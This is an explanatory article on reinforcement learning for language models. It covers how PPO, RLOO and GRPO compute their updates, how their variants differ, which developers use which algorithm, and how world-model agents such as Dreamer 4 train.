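# Why policy-gradient methods dominate reinforcement learning of language models

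## Text generation as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining) and, usually, to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Most developers use policy-gradient methods, which sample answers from the model, score them and raise the probability of the better ones. The best-known are PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the dominant methods in the classical settings of reinforcement learning instead learn to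 predict future reward, because pure policy gradients are so noisy. Researchers disagree about why language models differ, and much of the disagreement is about what kind of problem writing text is.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat to introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The state is the temperature of the room, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each temperature. The transition is how the temperature changes next, which depends on physics and which the thermostat influences but does not control. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor make up a Markov decision process,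 where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

### States, actions and transitions for text

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Yang and colleagues treat this as a reinforcement learning problem in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, which the model picks from a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 to 150,000 tokens. The policy is the language model itself, which gives a probability distribution over the next token given the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the end of the answer.

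The transition appends the chosen token to the text, so the only randomness is in which token the policy samples. *From r to Q* (2024) writes the transition as f(s, a) = s | a, where | means concatenation. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 times 6?" and the model has written "The answer is". If it then samples the token "102", the next state is the prompt followed by "The answer is 102", with probability one.

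In single-turn text generation, the trainer knows the dynamics exactly before any training and can return to any earlier state by copying a string, which is impossible in a physical room. The trainer still doesn't know the reward, which an outside procedure has to supply, or the value of a half-written answer, which is the reward the policy can expect if it continues from there. That value depends on everything the policy might write next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible continuations of 100 tokens, so the trainer can't calculate the value by enumerating them, even with the transition rule known.

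Rewards for text are usually sparse, with every token receiving zero except the last, which receives the score for the finished answer. Developers also normally set the discount factor γ to 1, so rewards are not discounted. With γ at 0.99, the first token of a 500-token answer would receive less than 1% of the credit for the result. Lambert sees no principled reason to give early tokens less credit when the score applies to the whole answer.

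### The whole answer as one action

If the score belongs to the whole answer, and nothing happens between tokens except the model's own choices, one can drop the tokens from the description. In a general decision process the probability of a rollout is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's transitions. For text every transition factor equals 1, which leaves

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

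where x is the prompt, y the answer and θ the parameters of the model. The expected reward for a prompt is then the average of r(x, y) over answers drawn from this distribution. No intermediate state appears in it.

Treating a whole response as one action makes text generation a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees a context, chooses one action and receives a reward, and the episode ends. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, uses this setup: the environment presents a customer's prompt, takes a response, returns a score and ends the episode. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang et al., 2024) explains that this is valid when transitions are deterministic, because the prompt and the sequence of tokens then determine every state. The states add no further information, so the entire sequence can be treated as a single action.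 However, the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the length of the response.

According to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the main appeal of the bandit view is that the learner need not explore how its environment behaves. But the learner gets only a single reward for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens, with no indication of which tokens were responsible for it. In robot control, by contrast, designers often assume that a trajectory's reward is the sum of rewards for single steps, and a reward model fitted on that assumption can assign credit to the steps that recur in good trajectories.

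The token view and the bandit view describe the same model and the same expected reward, but they allow different ways of calculating the advantage, which is how much better a choice was than a reference level. PPO usually estimates a separate advantage for every token, while RLOO and GRPO usually compute one advantage per answer and apply it to all of its tokens.

### When tools or people reply

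Much recent training spans several turns. A coding agent runs a command, reads the output and runs another; an assistant asks a question and waits for the reply. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, a 2026 paper on software-engineering agents, defines the state as the prompt plus the history of tool calls and their outputs, and each action as a complete response that calls one of the tools. The text still grows by appending, but some of it, such as tool outputs and user replies, now comes from outside the model.

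*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) argues that moving from preference-based training to agent training changes the type of problem. It describes preference-based training as a degenerate decision process with one step and a certain outcome. Agent training is instead a partially observable process, in which the model may not know the full state of the world it observes and the next state is uncertain.

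An environment can be partially observed without being random. In a text game from *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model writes "go south" and is told that it is in front of a garden. The game's rules are deterministic, so the same command in the same situation always leads to the same place, but the model cannot derive the reply from the transcript because the map is hidden from it. A human user also adds randomness, since the same question can get a different reply on another day.

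| | One answer, token by token | One answer as a bandit | Episode with tools or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt plus tokens so far | Prompt | Prompt plus earlier actions and replies; more may be hidden |
| Action | Next token | Whole answer | A message or tool call, itself many tokens long |
| Transition | Append the token | Episode ends | The environment produces a reply |
| Reward | Usually at the last token | One score | At the end, along the way, or both |
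| Horizon | Number of tokens | 1 | Number of turns |

The bandit argument weakens here. If replies are random, the same sequence of actions can lead to different outcomes, so an "arm" would have to be a plan covering every possible reply. A trainer can still give the whole episode one score and apply it to every token the model wrote. The gradient remains valid, but randomness in the environment makes the estimate noisier. Lambert adds that discounting may become relevant again, since tool calls in the third and thirtieth turns are distinct decisions with different long-term consequences.

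In practice, learning what follows an action now requires running the tool or asking the person. That may take a few milliseconds in a file system and much longer elsewhere.

### Update rules and sources of experience

In *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide the algorithms into two main families by what they optimise. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters directly. REINFORCE, the simplest example, samples a complete rollout, adds up its reward, and shifts the parameters to make the actions in that rollout more likely, in proportion to the total reward.

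A value-based method learns the expected reward of states or actions and gets its policy from those estimates. Q-learning is the standard example. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow action a in state s, and after each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\big).$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, b is any action available in that state, and α is the step size, between 0 and 1. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and a target, which is the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Using an estimate in place of reward not yet observed is called bootstrapping. The policy takes the action with the highest Q.

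A pretrained language model can serve as the policy in a policy-gradient method without modification, because it already outputs a probability for every token. Value-based methods need extra components. For example, ILQL, which Yang and colleagues describe, learns Q-values from stored data and uses them during generation to shift the model's token scores towards higher reward. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches by training a policy (the actor) alongside a second network (the critic) that predicts future reward. PPO is an actor-critic method, although it uses its critic only to make the policy gradient less noisy.

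Whether a method is model-based or model-free is a separate distinction. A model-based method learns to predict what the environment will do, then trains or plans with those predictions. In Dyna, an early example, the learner fits a transition model to its real experience and trains on transitions the model generates. A model-free method learns only from experience in the environment.

"Policy gradient" refers to an update rule and "model-based" to a source of experience, so a method can be both. The policy gradient is computed from sampled rollouts, their rewards and the policy's own probabilities. The transition probabilities drop out of the formula because they do not depend on the policy's parameters. The arithmetic is therefore the same whether the output came from a real terminal or a neural network imitating one, though a poor imitation will give worse results. *World Models as an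 Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Sherry Yang, 2026) relies on this in proposing to train the policy on rollouts inside a world model, which it defines as three learned parts covering the dynamics, the rewards and the distribution of tasks. GRPO run that way would be both policy-gradient and model-based. GRPO run on real mathematics problems is policy-gradient and model-free, while Q-learning in a video game is value-based and model-free. Evidence that policy gradients beat Q-learning for text would not, by itself, show whether simulated experience is useful.

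Yang and colleagues find that nearly all reinforcement learning of language models is model-free in this sense. They also suggest that the whole procedure could count as model-based, since pretraining builds a model of how language continues and later training optimises a policy on top of it. This interpretation seems strained for single-turn text. In their own formalisation, the next-token probabilities are the policy, and the transition only appends the chosen token to the text, so there is no need to predict the next state. The interpretation is more plausible when the text to be predicted is a tool's output or a user's reply.

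### The two training regimes and their objective

Developers get the reward in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. It usually learns this using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between the two scores. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce answers that score higher. According to Lambert, the InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 examples for the initial fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning stage.

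In verifiable-reward training, often called RLVR, a verifier takes the place of the reward model. Liu and colleagues give unit tests for code and theorem checks for mathematics as typical cases; matching a final answer against a known solution is another. Lambert follows the method from Tülu 3, an openly documented model that used it in a small last stage on some 10,000 prompts, to DeepSeek R1, whose developers trained on reasoning problems until the benchmark results levelled off. R1's recipe also ended with a stage that mixed verifiers for reasoning with reward models for general requests, so the two regimes can share a single run. The update rule does not have to change between them. Either way the algorithm receives a prompt, an answer and a number. (Whether a reward model should itself count as a learned piece of the environment is contested.)

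What the policy maximises in RLHF is the expected reward minus a charge for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over answers that the current policy writes, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. Because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, one can apply the penalty token by token. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.5, the log-ratio is about 1.6, and with β at 0.05 choosing that token reduces the reward by 0.08. *Training language models to follow instructions with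 human feedback* uses the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy keeps raising the learned score after the answers stop improving.

The exact solution is known. Gao and colleagues write it out for a close relative of this objective, with the penalty measured from the previous iteration's policy, and the same algebra with a fixed reference gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

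The optimal policy reweights the answers that the reference model already produces. If the reference model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy solves it in about 45% of attempts at β = 0.5 and in more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. Computing the optimal policy's exact probabilities would require an infeasible sum over every possible answer, so practical algorithms work from samples.

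Verifiable-reward training often omits the penalty. Lambert reports that it has become less common with the move to reasoning models and that many implementations turn it off entirely, which is equivalent to setting β to zero. A likely reason is that a neural reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's writing drifts from the text the model learned to score. An answer checker avoids this problem, although a weak test suite can still reward a wrong program.

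### The explanations in dispute

Researchers explain the dominance of policy-gradient methods in different ways. Yang and colleagues attribute it to environments that trainers can reset and sample from at will, and to the memory saved by leaving out a critic. A commenter on the LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* similarly argues that in verifiable-reward training, developers already have the environment and can often run it with fewer resources than a learned imitation. Gao and colleagues, like Ahmadian and colleagues before them, emphasise pretraining, because a model that starts out competent can learn from cruder gradient estimates than a randomly initialised network can. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) argues that value learning has been neglected, and the survey by Yang and colleagues also lists value-based methods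 among the field's open gaps. Sherry Yang holds that learned world models will be needed wherever interaction is expensive, as in robotics, machine-learning engineering and laboratory science.

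## How PPO, RLOO and GRPO compute their updates

PPO, RLOO and GRPO all build on REINFORCE, a formula for the gradient that Ronald Williams published in 1992. They differ mainly in the baseline they subtract from each reward and in how they limit the size of an update.

### The REINFORCE gradient

The quantity to increase is the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau),$$

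where τ is a rollout, R(τ) its total reward and p_θ(τ) its probability under the current policy. Differentiating gives a sum of ∇p_θ(τ) R(τ) over all rollouts. There are far too many rollouts to add up, and a trainer can't estimate this sum by sampling either, because ∇p_θ is not a probability distribution and nobody can draw rollouts from it.

Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, removes the obstacle with the log-derivative identity. By the chain rule, ∇log p = ∇p / p, and therefore ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this into the sum gives

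$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

This is an average over rollouts from the policy itself, so the trainer can sample a few hundred of them and take the mean. The probability of a rollout is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum depend on θ. What remains is

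$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The gradient of log π points in the direction that makes the sampled token more likely. If the policy gave that token a probability of 0.2, the update raises its score in proportion to 0.8 and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. The reward scales these changes. The algorithm never differentiates the reward, so the reward can come from a test suite that returns 0 or 1 just as well as from a neural network.

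An action cannot affect rewards that arrived before it, so the trainer can replace R(τ) with the return G_t, the sum of rewards from step t onwards. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. When the only reward comes at the end of the answer, G_t equals R(τ) for every token.

### Why a baseline adds no bias

Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, and a reward model scores them 11 and 10. A single parameter controls the probabilities, and the gradient of log π with respect to it is +0.5 for the first answer and −0.5 for the second. Sampling the first answer gives a gradient estimate of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and sampling the second gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The true gradient is their average, 0.25, so each estimate is at least twenty times too large in magnitude, and the second has the wrong sign. If the trainer first subtracts 10.5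 from both scores, the estimates become 0.5 × 0.5 and (−0.5) × (−0.5), which both equal 0.25, so the estimate no longer depends on which answer is sampled.

Subtracting a baseline b(s) is safe as long as it does not depend on which action the policy sampled. Its contribution to the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

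The probabilities of all actions sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This is why even a badly chosen baseline doesn't bias the gradient estimate, though it can leave the estimate noisy.

A natural baseline is the value of the state, since the return minus this value estimates the advantage. PPO estimates the value with a critic, while RLOO and GRPO estimate it from the rewards of several answers to the same prompt.

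### PPO

Generating answers is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

$$\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

which compares the token's probability now with its probability when the old policy sampled it. Weighting each token's advantage by this ratio is a form of importance sampling, the standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. If the ratio moves far from 1, however, the weighted objective can produce destructively large updates. PPO therefore maximises a clipped version:

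$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t[L_t], \qquad L_t = \begin{cases} A_t\,\min(\rho_t,\,1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t \ge 0,\\ A_t\,\max(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t < 0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the updates raise its probability until it reaches 0.36, where the ratio is 1.2. Past that point the objective is flat, so the token contributes no gradient. If its advantage is negative, the updates lower its probability until it reaches 0.24. Clipping never blocks a correction in the other direction. If updates to other tokens lower the probability of a token with positive advantage to 0.20, its gradient still acts to raise it.

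On the first gradient step on each batch, the ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. Lambert notes that developers often run PPO and GRPO with only one step per batch, which leaves clipping unused and makes the update close to plain REINFORCE. Tülu 3 used four PPO iterations per batch for its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models but only one for the 405-billion model, to keep training stable. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, takes sixteen gradient steps per batch.

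The critic supplies the advantages A_t. It is usually another copy of the language model with an output that predicts, at each token, the reward still to come. PPO trains it by regression: the loss is the squared difference between its prediction and a target computed from the rollout. To turn the predictions into advantages, PPO normally uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE). This starts from the one-step prediction error,

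$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is positive when the situation after a token looks better than the critic had expected before it. GAE then adds up the later errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

In one example, a correct three-token answer earns a reward of 1 at the end, with γ = 1. The critic predicts 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5 before the three tokens, so the prediction errors are 0.5, −0.25 and 0.5. With λ = 0, these errors are the advantages, so PPO discourages the second token even though the answer was right. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before that token, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5. With λ = 0.95, a common default for language models, the advantages are about 0.71, 0.23 and 0.5.

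The parameter λ trades bias against noise. With a low λ, the advantage estimate depends mostly on the critic and is biased by its mistakes. With λ = 1, the estimate uses the actual outcome, which includes all the randomness of the later tokens. Even at λ = 0.95, the estimate depends heavily on the critic in a long answer. An error 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so a reward at the end of a thousand-token answer affects the opening tokens almost entirely through the critic's predictions.

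A full RLHF run with PPO can hold four networks in memory: the policy, the frozen reference model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the critic. The ratio also uses the "old" policy, but the trainer only has to store that policy's probabilities for the sampled tokens, not a fifth network. The policy and the critic both need training, and training a network takes much more memory than only running it.

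### RLOO and GRPO

RLOO samples K answers to each prompt and uses the mean reward of the other K − 1 as the baseline for each answer:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

Leaving out an answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer, as the proof above requires. RLOO then weights every token in the answer by the same number, the answer's reward minus the baseline. Its basic form has no probability ratio or clipping.

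GRPO also samples a group of answers, of size G, but it subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

GRPO puts this advantage into PPO's clipped objective, token by token. The DeepSeekMath paper introduced the method in 2024. Lambert gives two proposed benefits of dropping the critic. Doing so saves the memory for an extra set of weights, and it avoids training a value function from a language model, for which researchers have no settled best practice.

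Dr. GRPO, a 2025 revision whose name stands for "GRPO Done Right", still subtracts the mean reward but no longer divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

| Method | Calculation for the correct answer | Advantage, correct answer | Advantage, each wrong answer |
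|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RLOO | 1 − 0 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1 − 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for GRPO instead. RLOO's figures are exactly 4/3 times Dr. GRPO's, and the general factor is G/(G − 1). Including an answer's own reward in the mean therefore only shrinks the gradient by a constant factor, which a slightly higher learning rate can offset.

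When all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem in 10% of attempts, all the answers get the same reward in about 66% of groups of four, compared with about 19% of groups of sixteen. Larger groups also give a more accurate mean reward, and developers often run GRPO with many more answers per prompt than with PPO.

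The methods also apply the KL penalty in different places. PPO subtracts it from the reward at each token, so the critic's targets include it. RLOO sums it over the whole answer and subtracts the total from the answer's score. GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. If a verifier provides the reward and there is no KL penalty, GRPO needs only one large network, the policy.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

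In a group where a fraction p of answers is correct and the rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). It is largest when half the answers are right and small when nearly all are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. Dr. GRPO skips this division. With its method, the absolute advantages in a group of sixteen with one correct answer add up to 23% of the total for an evenly split group, compared with 48% under GRPO.

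The paper that introduced Dr. GRPO treats this weighting as a bias and removes it. Lambert points out a drawback of removing it, which is that problems where only one attempt in many succeeds get less weight, and the policy may have the most to learn from those problems.

A clearer fault appears when the correct answer depends on chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. A model maximises this reward by reporting the true probability. In a synthetic test, 10,000 questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers, and a minimal model chose among 99 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. With GRPO, the model moved to 0.99 whenever the true rate was above one half and to 0.01 whenever it was below.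 PPO, RLOO and GRPO without the division produced accurate probabilities.

The result held for a real language model. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B on data from CRISPR gene-editing experiments to predict whether disabling a given gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, was 0.29 for GRPO and at most 0.04 for the other three methods. All four methods got 67% or 68% of yes-or-no predictions right, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

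Suppose the event happens 70% of the time and the model's guesses cluster around 0.8. A guess that is 0.01 higher gains about 0.0125 in reward when the event happens and loses about 0.05 when it doesn't. On average, the loss (0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015) outweighs the gain (0.7 × 0.0125 ≈ 0.009), which pulls the guesses back towards 0.7. But all the answers in a group face the same outcome, and their rewards are about four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor of four, so the gain and the loss become about the same size. Because the gain occurs 70% of the time and the loss only 30%, the guesses rise until they reach the limit.

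A mathematics problem with one right answer has no such randomness, so this failure cannot arise. It matters for forecasting and for experiments with noisy results.

### Repairs for long answers and stale samples

Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. If two wrong answers of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens have the same advantage, the loss penalizes each token of the longer one a tenth as much. A model can thus reduce the penalty per token for a wrong answer by writing more. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length instead, so each token counts the same regardless of answer length. DAPO gets the same effect by dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch.

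The other main group of repairs concerns the probability ratio. The derivation of the policy gradient assumes that the current policy generated the samples, which is never quite true in large systems. Reasoning models can generate 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, and most processors would sit idle if they all waited for the slowest answer. Developers therefore run generation and training concurrently, either on separate machines or by alternating between them, and accept samples from slightly older versions of the policy. Even with identical weights, the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities because they use different numerical precision and low-level code. These discrepancies are worst in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token.

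PPO clips these ratios crudely. A token that had a probability of 0.01 stops receiving gradient once its probability reaches 0.012, so a rare but important reasoning step can become more common only slowly. Later methods change the limit on the ratio and how tokens that exceed it are treated. The bounds in this table come from Lambert, who adapts a 2026 comparison by Marek and Ryabinin.

| Method | Ratio computed for | Typical bounds | Effect outside the bounds |
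|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Each token | 0.8 to 1.2 | No gradient if the token has already moved the desired way |
| DAPO | Each token | 0.8 to 1.28 | As in PPO |
| GSPO | The whole answer | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | As in PPO, for the whole answer at once |
| CISPO | Each token | Up to 2.0 | The weight stops growing; the gradient remains |
| IcePop | Each token | 0.5 to 5.0 | No gradient, whatever the sign of the advantage |

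DAPO raises only the upper clipping bound, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more. It also discards groups whose answers all succeeded or all failed, and it penalises overly long answers.

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) computes one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. The rationale is that the correction should apply to the same unit as the reward. Suppose one token in a 10,000-token answer has tripled in probability and the rest have not changed. PPO would drop that token from the update if its advantage were positive. GSPO keeps the entire answer because the geometric mean is only 1.0001. GSPO's bounds look so narrow because averaging keeps the ratio close to 1.

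CISPO (Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization) limits the ratio itself and treats it as a fixed weight on an ordinary REINFORCE update. Every token still contributes to the update, but this introduces some bias. IcePop instead masks out tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the training and inference systems, on the assumption that their gradients are unreliable.

Marek and Ryabinin also point out that the baseline proof relies on the average of ∇log π being zero, which is true only if the samples come from the same distribution that the trainer differentiates. When the generating software uses slightly different probabilities, a small drift remains and pushes the weights in the same direction whichever token the policy sampled. Their correction, score centering, subtracts the expected value of ∇log π under the generator's own probabilities. To limit storage, it records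 only the generator's most likely tokens at each position and approximates the others.

The choice among these variants may matter little at small scale. In *APPO*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained two models to use tools and averaged their scores over ten benchmarks in mathematics and knowledge-intensive questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting with tools but no training scored 36.3, while GRPO, REINFORCE++, DAPO, GPPO and CISPO scored between 50.4 and 51.5. On Qwen2.5-7B, prompting with tools scored 30.9 and the five algorithms scored between 54.8 and 58.0. The gain from training with any of these algorithms was several times larger than the gap between the best and worst of them, and their order differed between the two models. Wang and colleagues ran the five algorithms as baselines for their own method, which scored higher. Both models were also small and did not use a mixture of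 experts, whereas GSPO and CISPO came from organisations that train very large mixture-of-experts models, where the instabilities are greater.

### Which models use which algorithm

OpenAI used PPO to train OpenAI Five, the system that mastered the video game Dota 2, before using it for InstructGPT in 2022. Many early language-model projects followed InstructGPT in using PPO, and Tülu 3 still used it in 2024.

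GRPO became prominent with DeepSeek-R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report of January 2025. DeepSeek's earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning had depended on supervised data that was slow to collect, and the researchers wanted to see if a model could learn to reason without it. For R1-Zero, they applied GRPO directly to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 base model. The rewards came from two simple rules. One checked whether the answer was correct, and the other checked whether the response followed a template that separated the reasoning from the final answer.

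No stage of training R1 itself required a critic. The researchers kept the reinforcement learning but first fine-tuned the model on a small amount of human-designed data, to fix the form of its output and improve performance. They then sampled answers from the resulting model, used the good ones for another round of supervised fine-tuning, and finished with the mixed verifier and reward-model training described earlier.

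Three methods from other developers of open-weight models keep GRPO's group baseline, which compares several answers to one prompt, but change the rest of the algorithm. In 2025, MiniMax introduced CISPO in its report on the MiniMax-M1 model, Alibaba's Qwen team published GSPO, and IcePop appeared in *Every Step Evolves*, a report on training a trillion-parameter reasoning model.

DeepSeek has stayed with GRPO. The model card for its V4 series describes training separate specialists for different domains with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then merging them by on-policy distillation, in which one model learns from the specialists' probabilities on text it writes itself. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports no new post-training algorithm. DeepSeek subtracts the group's mean reward and masks tokens from policy versions that are too old. The paper attributes essentially all of the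 gains from post-training to better synthetic tasks and environments. Because DeepSeek held the algorithm fixed, the gains are evidence that it was good enough to keep improving the model, but not that another would have done worse.

Xiaomi's engineers also call their algorithm GRPO in *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026), although it keeps little of the 2024 formula. Each step uses 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, or about 25,000 rollouts. The advantage starts as the reward minus the group mean, with no division by the standard deviation. For many coding tasks, a grading agent then shifts some of the positive advantage from poorer passing solutions to better ones. The loss is a REINFORCE term that multiplies each token's log-probability by its advantage and its probability ratio. As in IcePop, a mask removes tokens whose ratio falls outside set bounds, initially 0.2 to 5.0. If the policy's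 output becomes too uniform during training, the engineers widen the bounds for positive advantages and narrow them for negative ones. They do the opposite if it becomes too random.

In a 2026 technical report, "GRPO" may therefore mean little more than REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline and some protection against stale samples. This form is closer to RLOO than to PPO.

Closed laboratories disclose little about their algorithms. Lambert includes OpenAI's o1 among the reasoning models trained with these methods, but OpenAI has not published the update rule. He also writes that many unnamed leading laboratories have "quietly" reported using score centering, which would imply that they use policy gradients. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Xiaomi are known to use policy gradients, but for the strongest closed models this is still a plausible inference.

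## The view that exact, resettable environments leave little for a learned model

A learned model of an environment lets an agent practise without using the environment itself. This helps most when real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous. According to one explanation of current practice, attempts are rarely like this in training on text, because the trainer already has an exact environment and can restart it at will.

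Taken alone, this explains why training is model-free but does little to explain the choice of update rule. However, easy restarts also suit policy gradients. PPO, RLOO and GRPO normally use a rollout for a few updates at most and then discard it, and RLOO and GRPO also need several answers to the same prompt. A trainer can get these by resubmitting the prompt, while a robot can't return to exactly the same starting position for each attempt.

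### What a learned model buys

According to *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), a study of agents for Atari video games, an agent with a world model needs real interaction only to learn how the game behaves, and improves its policy by trial and error inside the model.

Dreamer 4, an agent for the video game Minecraft, is an extreme example. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set it the task of mining a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent was not allowed to play the game during training. Its only data was 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with video, the players' actions and a log of events such as crafting a tool.

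Training has three stages. The first trains a world model to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and actions. The second adds small output networks that imitate the human players and predict rewards from the event log. In the third, the policy acts inside the world model, and reinforcement learning improves it on this imagined play. The update is a form of policy gradient, although it uses only the sign of each advantage. It also uses a critic and a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the imitation policy.

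Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the real game, over 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. The iron pickaxe rate was 11% for an agent that started from Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, and only imitated the recordings. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent, which learned from about 100 times as much video, made sticks in 53% of episodes and rarely got further. The diamond rate is low, but no previous agent had obtained a diamond without first playing the game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 4's predecessor, DreamerV3, found diamonds without any human data but trained for up to 100 million steps in the real environment.

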